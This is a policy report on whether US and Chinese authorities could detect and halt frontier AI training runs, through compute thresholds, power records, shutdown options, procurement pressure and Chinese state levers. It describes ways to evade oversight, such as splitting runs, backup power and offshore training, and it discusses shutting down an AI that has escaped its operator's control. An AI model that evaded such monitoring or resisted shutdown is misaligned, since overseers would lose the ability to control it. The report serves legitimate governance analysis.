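Power companies have records of both rented and owned sites. Based on the figures for New Carlisle, a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 160 megawatts, which a utility cannot supply without planning for it. About 11,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in nine months, but they would be much harder to identify because they would draw less than 20 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres.

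Some new sites will make most of their own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. They would be missing from a utility's list of large customers, but they would be hard to hide because they need fuel and permits. In July 2026, for example, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt Oracle site.

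Satellite images can show that a site exists and roughly how large it is, but officials need information from inside the data centre to learn what its chips are computing.

Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports and send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which would protect the customer's secrets. That limit also weakens the method when most chips are busy serving users, because a busy chip is then no longer suspicious.

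An inspector who could read the operator's records of current jobs would learn much more. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as technically ready, but monitoring through software alone as far from ready. The main obstacle to inspections is therefore legal. The Defense Production Act lets officials carry out inspections for studies of the country's industrial capacity. They could argue that this power covers AI data centres, but a law that said so would be safer.

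### What a compute threshold misses

All these methods work best for a single large pre-training run, but much of a model's ability may come from elsewhere. Caputo argued in January 2025 that scaling up pre-training was yielding less than before and that laws built around it would go out of date. He cited reports of disappointing results at leading developers and the limited supply of training text. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments), while leading models were already trained on about 15 trillion.

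Training runs have kept growing since then, so his doubts about pre-training look premature. His warning about regulation has held up better, given recent gains from post-training and longer computation.

A threshold can miss post-training if it applies to each run separately. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Neither run passes a threshold of 10^26, but together they come to 1.3 × 10^26. SB 53 deals with this by counting later training towards the model's total. A halt order would need a similar rule, and officials would then have to know each model's training history as well as the size of its current run.

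Running a finished model for longer is not training, so no training threshold applies to it. A data centre where one model works on a hard problem for hours may look much like one where the same model answers thousands of short questions.

Caputo sees a further problem for officials who rely on knowing which few companies are at the frontier. If developers can reach the frontier without enormous pre-training runs, more companies will get there, and officials will no longer be able to find them all with a few phone calls.

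*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regulators could lower the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computing. This would help with more efficient training but do little about gains from longer computation, which do not depend on the size of the training run. For now, a 10^26 threshold covers most of the runs a government would worry about, but it is becoming a poorer guide to which models are most capable.

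### Who could end a run

The quickest way to end a training run is for the developer to stop the job, which an engineer can do in minutes. If the developer refuses, officials have to turn to whoever controls the building, the network or the electricity.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges these options as a ladder with six rungs. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise. The paper covers a deployed AI system that has escaped its operator's control. Training differs in several ways, so the ladder needs some adjustment.

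| Rung | Who would act | Use against a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The developer knows about its own run, but officials may not |
| Voluntary network disconnection or withdrawal of access | Developer or cloud company | A cloud company can end a customer's access to the machines |
| Model-level shutdown | Developer | Ends the run within minutes |
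| Facility-level shutdown | Data centre operator | Effective, but also interrupts the site's other work |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Usually little effect |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Depends on the site's own power supply |

Cutting a data centre's outside network connection would do little to stop training, since the chips exchange results over a network inside the building. It could interrupt a run spread over several sites and would make it hard for engineers elsewhere to fix faults. Cutting the connection is more effective against a model in use, because users and other computers have to reach it from outside.

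A training run would be much easier for officials to find than the system Colgan and colleagues consider, because a finished model could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible. The developer also normally remains in control of a model during training. The most likely obstacle to a halt is therefore a company that could stop training but does not want to.

If companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues conclude, "the realistic route to a shutdown runs through the courts". The same applies to training if the government can name a law that the run violates. Once it had a valid order, the government could enforce it in the ordinary way, with fines, arrests for contempt and, if necessary, federal marshals at the data centre, and would not need to cut off the electricity.

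Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. That is a little harsh on the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers the technical means of shutdown. But the act would work mainly through the developer, and a government also needs a plan for a developer that refuses.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues write that if the government concluded tomorrow that it had to cut an AI system's power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not designed for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, or for the possibility that computing in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

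The federal government's main emergency power over electricity is meant mainly to keep power available, not to cut it off. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, examines how the department used the section to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan running. The department declared an emergency even though state and federal regulators had found that the area did not need the plant. The case shows that officials are willing to stretch this power, but ordering a customer to be disconnected would go considerably further than ordering a plant to stay connected.

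The government has moved data centres off the grid for other reasons. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to backup generators so that residents had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, a federal emergency order let an electricity distributor direct its largest customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

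These measures qualify the Brown finding somewhat, because they show that officials can arrange to take a data centre off the grid at short notice. But the officials were trying to prevent blackouts. If the department used the same authority to halt training when electricity was plentiful, the developer would tell a judge that the claimed shortage was a pretext. The measures also relied on the data centres having another source of power, so the computing could continue.

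The pretext problem would matter less in a civilisational emergency, when people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. For this reason, Colgan and colleagues chose to consider a moderately dangerous system. A dispute over a training run would probably begin with worrying test results, so a utility's lawyers would have time to ask what authority the government had. Most utilities would be reluctant to cut off a major customer without a clear answer.

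### Backup power

Even a lawful disconnection from the grid might not stop the chips. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection.

Several disturbances in Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres, show how this can happen. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days. A year earlier, a transmission line failure led to a sudden 1.5-gigawatt disturbance in the state.

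A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that 3.8 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid, the largest such loss in the history of the regional grid operator, PJM. The lost demand was more than three times the power drawn by the New Carlisle site. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, gives a lower figure, says the drop took only seconds, and expects mandatory "ride-through" rules requiring data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

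A sudden loss of demand is dangerous for a grid because power plants keep producing electricity that nobody is using. If officials wanted to disconnect several gigawatt-sized sites at once, the grid operator would probably insist on doing it in stages, which might add hours to a halt but probably not days.

Backup power is a smaller obstacle to halting training than to stopping a dangerous system in use, which can do harm every hour it keeps running. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Three days on generators would add about 10^25 FLOP, or 3% of a 90-day run. If the run still had forty days left, the halt would prevent most of the remaining training, unless the operator kept refuelling the generators.

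Some training sites may have no backup power for their chips. A developer can restart an interrupted run from saved weights, so an operator can save money by leaving out the generators. Microsoft said it had done this for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. Disconnecting that site from the grid would stop training there almost immediately. Disconnection would have little effect on a site that generates its own electricity. Officials would have to cut off the gas or send someone to turn off the turbines.

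Cutting the power is therefore useful in fewer cases than it seems. A data centre operator willing to obey can switch off the chips itself, and one that refuses can keep running without the grid if it has generators and enough fuel. The measure works best against an operator that refuses and has little power of its own. Even then, the government would have to persuade a utility that cutting the power was lawful.

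Parts of the government may also want AI data centres to keep running. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and disclosed that Grok, xAI's model, had been used to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. A president who wanted to cut that site's power would first have to overrule the Defense Department or find it another AI supplier.

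## US government purchasing, funding and ownership as pressure on developers

A government that cannot lawfully order a halt may still be able to make training harder or more expensive. Officials can end a developer's government contracts, bar other contractors from using its models, or withhold research money, land, power or chips. A state that owns shares in the developer can also vote them.

Most of these measures would act too slowly to stop a training run already under way, because a developer that loses a contract still has its machines. The Energy Department could still decline to lease the four sites it selected for private AI data centres in July 2025, but that would affect only future data centres. Cutting off a developer's rented computing would end a run at once, but the cloud company would have to do it.

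The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how much pressure the government can apply. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model more widely and was not trying to slow its training, so the dispute does not show whether the government would want to halt training.

### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits in practice, because it could neither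 see how the military used Claude nor block a particular use.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations.

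Relations had already soured by December. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, had asked Amodei a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

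### The sanctions

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Civilian agencies quickly restricted their use of Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that day, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. The following Monday, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work involving Anthropic's models.

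The Pentagon could not move so fast. Claude was deeply integrated into its Maven Smart System, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and insiders told Axios that competing models might need months to come close to Claude's performance in warfare (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If replacing Claude would take six months, the Pentagon was in a weak position to threaten its supplier.

### The court rulings

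Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions on 26 March. She found that Anthropic was likely to succeed on its claims of First Amendment retaliation, denial of due process and violation of the procurement statute, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

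Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, reached largely the same conclusion. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

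The judge held that the sanctions punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose a "secondary boycott" on military contractors. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation made under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war.

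On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also raised the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

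For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the broader ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

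If both rulings survive, a government that wanted a halt could stop buying from a developer but could not easily make everyone else do the same. Its reasons would matter too. A rule against buying from any company that trains above 10^26 FLOP would be based on conduct and treat every developer alike. Hegseth, by contrast, sanctioned one company the day after its chief executive publicly criticised the Pentagon, which made retaliation much easier to prove.

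### How much the contracts were worth

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, or $100 million a year when spread over two years. That was about 0.5% of the company's annualised revenue, which was close to $20 billion when the sanctions began, according to LightSource. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling in mid-2025. The table also spreads these over two years, which may understate the agreement's share of OpenAI's revenue, because OpenAI's agreement was due to finish sooner. The OpenAI revenue figure comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

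| Developer | Annual revenue | Pentagon agreement as a share of revenue | Wider exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $20 billion, annualised, in early March 2026 | 0.5% | Military contractors among its customers, investors and suppliers |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion in 2025 | 0.8% | Rents computing from companies that supply the military |
| Google | More than $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | Less than 0.1% | Sells cloud services to the military |
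| xAI | No reliable figure | Unknown | Elon Musk's SpaceX earns billions from NASA and the military |

Meta offered its Llama models to federal agencies for free in 2025, so it had little federal AI revenue to lose. The table leaves out classified work and sales through other contractors, and the $200 million figures are contract ceilings, not actual spending. But the direct contracts would have to be many times larger for their loss to threaten any of these companies, except perhaps xAI.

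The secondary effects could be much greater. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. If "multiple billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion, the loss would be 10% to 25% of its annualised revenue in early March, or 20 to 50 times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement.

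Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses high because it was asking for an injunction. Still, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic kept growing despite the sanctions. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from 500 at the end of February to more than 1,000 by early April, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion around the start of June, as Particle News reports in *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Lin's injunction blocked most of the sanctions after about a month, so these figures do not show what the full sanctions would have done. But at that rate of growth, Anthropic could have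 made up a $5 billion loss in annual revenue in less than a month.

Hegseth's ban most threatened Anthropic's access to computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in the company and also supply the military. Taken literally, the ban would have required Amazon to stop renting the New Carlisle data centre to Anthropic, which would have had the same effect on any training there as an order to halt.

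Amazon might not have obeyed. Its best-known military cloud contract has a ceiling of $9 billion through 2028, shared with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An equal share would be $2.25 billion, far less than the $13 billion Amazon has invested in Anthropic. But Amazon has other federal business, some of it classified, so it would have risked more than its share of this contract by refusing. It would surely have gone to court before choosing between its federal business and Anthropic.

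The pressure also failed to change Anthropic's position. Almost eight months after Hegseth's deadline, the company was still fighting the designation in court, but it obeyed the export-control directive of June 2026 in less than five hours. Anthropic considered the two restrictions essential to its purpose, and a developer with weaker convictions might have given in. But halting training would hurt a developer far more than giving up two contract clauses, so the threat of lost sales alone would probably not make one stop.

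### The pause in virus research, 2014 to 2017

Withholding funding works better when the recipients have few other sources. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or help them spread between mammals through the air.

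The government stopped releasing new money for these experiments and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It needed no new law, because an agency can generally decide which research to support. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, counted 21 affected projects and later allowed ten to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Officials could grant exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

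The government made the same request to privately funded laboratories, but it had no grant to withhold if they refused. A decade later, it still had no general power over them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous virus research and asked officials for a strategy to deal with work that received no federal money, including proposals for legislation where their powers fell short.

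The first pause lasted a little over three years. The National Institutes of Health lifted it on 19 December 2017, and its parent department introduced a panel review of the riskiest proposals before they received funding.

The pause is a good model for university AI research that depends on federal grants or government computers, but a poor one for frontier training, because a company that gets less than 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon can pay for its next run without that money.

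### The government as a shareholder

By October 2026, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale included possible nationalisation among its political risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A smaller stake is easier to imagine, because the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That stake came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A stake in an AI developer on the same terms would give officials no power over training.

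Even ordinary voting shares would give a government little control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust will elect most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public investors will buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A government that bought 10% of those shares would have about 5% of the votes. Even if it bought all of them, it could not outvote the founders on those matters or elect a majority of the board.

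A "golden share" would be more useful because it gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, whatever the size of the holder's investment. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the company. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use the veto. A golden share can therefore change a company's decision quickly, although in this case the government wanted to keep a plant running rather than stop work.

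To halt training, the government's veto would have to cover the start of any training run above a stated size. The government would also need the right to order the company to suspend a run already in progress, and regular reports on the company's large computing jobs so that officials knew when to use that right. These rights would have to extend to subsidiaries and rented machines. Otherwise a developer could move the run to a company or data centre that the agreement did not cover.

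The government would need similar rights at every frontier developer, because a veto at Anthropic would not bind OpenAI or Google. It would do better to obtain these rights without a large financial stake. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 10% holding would be worth about $96 billion, and a halt that reduced the company's value by a fifth would cost taxpayers about $19 billion. The shares held by Anthropic's trust and founders' company already carry votes but no right to the company's earnings. A government share could work the same way, but the developers would have to agree to it, probably in exchange for something like federal land or approval of a merger.

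## China: an integrated system

The Chinese state already has something like a golden share in ByteDance, the creator of TikTok and one of the country's largest AI developers. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. But an official who wanted ByteDance to stop a training run would probably not go through the board, because in a system with a single chain of command, a telephone call from the right office may be enough.

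An order to halt training would have to reach nine companies, about as many as in the United States. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei are large technology groups with their own data centres. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are smaller and mainly develop models. Because the number of companies is similar, any advantage China has in speed has to come from how the state is organised.

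### From the party leadership to the developers

The Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, is at the top of China's political system. Below it are party commissions for particular subjects, then ministries, then provinces and cities. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* maps this bureaucracy and concludes that real power lies with the party. The party works through direct reporting lines and party committees inside state bodies.

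The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which writes and enforces most of the binding rules. It also serves as the office of a party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. An order from the top would therefore go through very few people before reaching the companies.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, matters nearly as much for a halt because it plans computing infrastructure. According to Sheehan, the leadership also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this, and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. The industry ministry sets technical standards, and the commerce ministry controls exports. Provinces and cities approve data centres, find them land and power, and often subsidise them.

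### How integrated it is in practice

Several scholars think a single chain of command is too simple a description of how China makes AI policy. According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, senior leaders' worry about online content lay behind China's rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies worked out the rules.

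*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and finds that the state usually holds a minority stake in AI companies and leaves daily management to the founders. Local governments tend to win companies over with money and enforce rules selectively, and the companies help shape the rules that govern them.

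Local governments also compete with one another. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña et al., 2025) describes regional clusters competing for talent and capital, although much of its evidence is several years old. A city that has attracted a developer with cheap land and power has reason to protect that developer, and Wu's work on central and local regulation suggests that companies know how to exploit this incentive.

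Most of this research is about how China promotes AI and drafts its rules, when the leadership has little to lose by bargaining. It is weaker evidence about an order that the leadership badly wants obeyed. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence, and such documents would not record an informal instruction.

The fragmentation could still delay a decision to halt, because a small leadership can act quickly only once it knows about the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese bodies with an interest in frontier AI and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate its risks. If a developer's tests produced an alarming result, it might have to compete with reassuring reports from other agencies before reaching the leadership.

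### What the AI rules cover

In July 2023, seven agencies issued China's best-known AI rules, the interim measures on generative AI. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A developer could therefore train a model of any size in private without being subject to the measures.

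The duties begin when a model is about to reach users. The draft measures required a security assessment before any public service opened. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the final version limits this to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most popular chatbots. Providers of these services must also file details of their algorithms with the CAC and, during an inspection, explain where their training data came from and how the algorithms work.

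Regulators can suspend the service if a provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Because of this power, Perez counted the measures among the seven AI instruments with a binding requirement to stop something.

One article does mention pre-training, requiring providers to use lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. An official looking for a pretext could probably find some pirated text in almost any large training set. But the penalty in the measures themselves is suspension of the service, which would have little effect on a developer that has not launched one.

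The focus on services makes sense given officials' concern with controlling information, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies as a central goal of the country's main AI rules. A model can't spread forbidden content if nobody can use it. The CAC's concerns have since widened. Sheehan points to a 2025 framework from two bodies under the CAC that covers extreme risks, including loss of human control, and is now guiding new technical standards.

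Newer rules come slightly closer to regulating training. A new article of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better risk prevention and supervision of AI, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that it creates no detailed duties. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued rules on ethical review that apply to AI research itself. These rules rely mainly on institutions reviewing their own work, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains, so a developer's own committee would have to object to its training run. The legislature has put a general AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft.

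### General powers and informal instructions

A formal order to halt training would probably rest on the Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024. In an emergency, the law lets governments at county level and above restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. That wording would easily cover a data centre. An emergency must be a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society, and it is debatable whether bad test results would qualify. The 2025 national emergency plan lists AI among the risks that officials should monitor, which would help the government's case.

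The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. As in the United States, cutting a site's outside connection would do little to stop training.

A developer could sue a ministry over such an order, but not the party leaders behind it. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, an order normally stays in force while the court considers the case. In Germany, by contrast, a lawsuit could have suspended the 2011 reactor order, and in the United States a judge blocked the TikTok ban hours before it was due to begin. A Chinese developer could not expect similar relief, so its lawyers could do little to delay a halt.

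Officials often act without first issuing a formal order. In November 2020 regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the roughly $34 billion listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, two days after the taxi app Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) stopped it from registering new users, then had it removed from app stores.

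Informal instructions have also covered computing hardware. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An instruction to stop using chips for a particular training run would differ mainly in its cost to the company.

Companies sometimes act before anyone tells them to. After new rules on human-like AI services appeared in 2026, some major platforms suspended role-play features while reviewing them, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Those were minor features, and a company would resist suspending work on its next frontier model much more strongly.

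Administrative guidance has a weakness too. If an official tells a developer by phone to stop "large" training runs, the developer may decide that its own run is not large, or divide it into smaller ones. A halt that lasted more than a few weeks would need a written threshold and someone to check that developers stayed below it.

### What Beijing can see

A Chinese data centre generates many official records. New projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year generally need an energy review before construction. That is an average load of about 570 kilowatts, enough for about 360 H100 chips at the New Carlisle site's rate of roughly 1.6 kilowatts per chip. A site that could finish a 10^26-operation run in nine months would need 11,000 H100s and use about thirty times the threshold. Chinese-made chips generally need more electricity for the same work, so a site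 that used them would be even easier to find.

State-owned companies deliver nearly all of China's electricity. Officials can therefore compare a data centre's electricity use with the amount approved, and can order the grid company to cut the supply. A site in the United States might avoid these controls by generating its own power, but that is less common in China.

The government also wants to manage computing as a national network. The NDRC has spent years directing new data centres towards western provinces with plentiful energy. The Cairo Review notes that the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, refers to "national monitoring and dispatch" of computing. Officials could eventually use such a system to see which centres were busy, though not necessarily what they were computing.

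The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The buyers mostly want to hide these chips from the American government, but chips that arrive under a false description are missing from Chinese records too. The chips still draw power, so smuggling is a bigger problem for counting chips than for finding large sites.

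Computing rented abroad is harder to control. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. Beijing cannot inspect those data centres or cut their power. It can tell the companies to stop, and they would probably obey because their executives and most of their staff live in China. If they did not, officials might take some time to find out.

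The most serious gap may be that government officials can help companies hide their activity. From 2017 the party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency company whose machines used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to the party's investigators, he had officials hide this by falsifying statistics and reclassifying the power use. The party expelled him in November 2021, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The sentence should discourage imitators, but the scheme lasted for years even though the machines used as much power as a large data centre.

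### State money, chips and listings

The government invests in AI mainly through a national fund that began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion. In mid-2026 the fund was reportedly completing talks to join DeepSeek's first round of outside investment. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in The Wire China, compares the state to the operator of a digital platform, attracting companies with subsidies, regulating how they deal with one another, and controlling what leaves. A stake in DeepSeek would let officials coordinate its models more closely with Chinese chips.

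The sums are small by frontier standards. The whole fund is smaller than the $13 billion Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and it has to cover everything from chip design to applications. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026, so the threat of losing state money would probably not have stopped its training.

Private investment may give the state a more useful way to halt training. Zhang reports that Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly as credits for its cloud service. If one of these developers trains on Alibaba's machines, officials could approach Alibaba as well as the developer, and Alibaba could cut off the run.

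Chips give officials more leverage. American export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy abroad, and the Chinese government influences which of the permitted imports they may accept. Huawei makes the main domestic alternative, which DeepSeek's V4 models can reportedly use. A developer that angered the government could be the last to receive chips from any supplier. As with American procurement, the delay would affect the next training run more than the current one.

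The authorities can also put pressure on developers through listings and sales. A Chinese developer that wants to sell shares in Hong Kong or New York must first file with the securities regulator, and the authorities can intervene late in the process, as they did with Ant. Investors who hope to cash out may fear a blocked listing more than a fine.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, classes 23 of them as AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, companies had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, including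 exports already under way.

A company must register any deal to sell a technology abroad, license its use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notice, much as the US Commerce Department can with an "is informed" letter. The company must identify the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose. This gives officials a record of deals that might move a model or its developer out of their reach.

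The most sensitive technologies could not leave China at all. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives as examples core technology from models trained on important state data and agents that serve the armed forces or central government.

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would normally require a licence, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not, as 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, barred foreigners from using models whose weights never left the company's servers.

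Neither government's controls directly restrict training at home. The Chinese draft could help keep training stopped, because the commerce ministry could refuse to let a developer move a restricted model to a foreign data centre and finish it there. But the draft also promises nearly automatic approval for publishing technology as open source and for exports to overseas computing centres that Chinese companies build and run. To make a halt last, the government would have to withdraw both exceptions. Otherwise, a developer could publish its partly trained weights or continue the run at its own computing centre in Malaysia.

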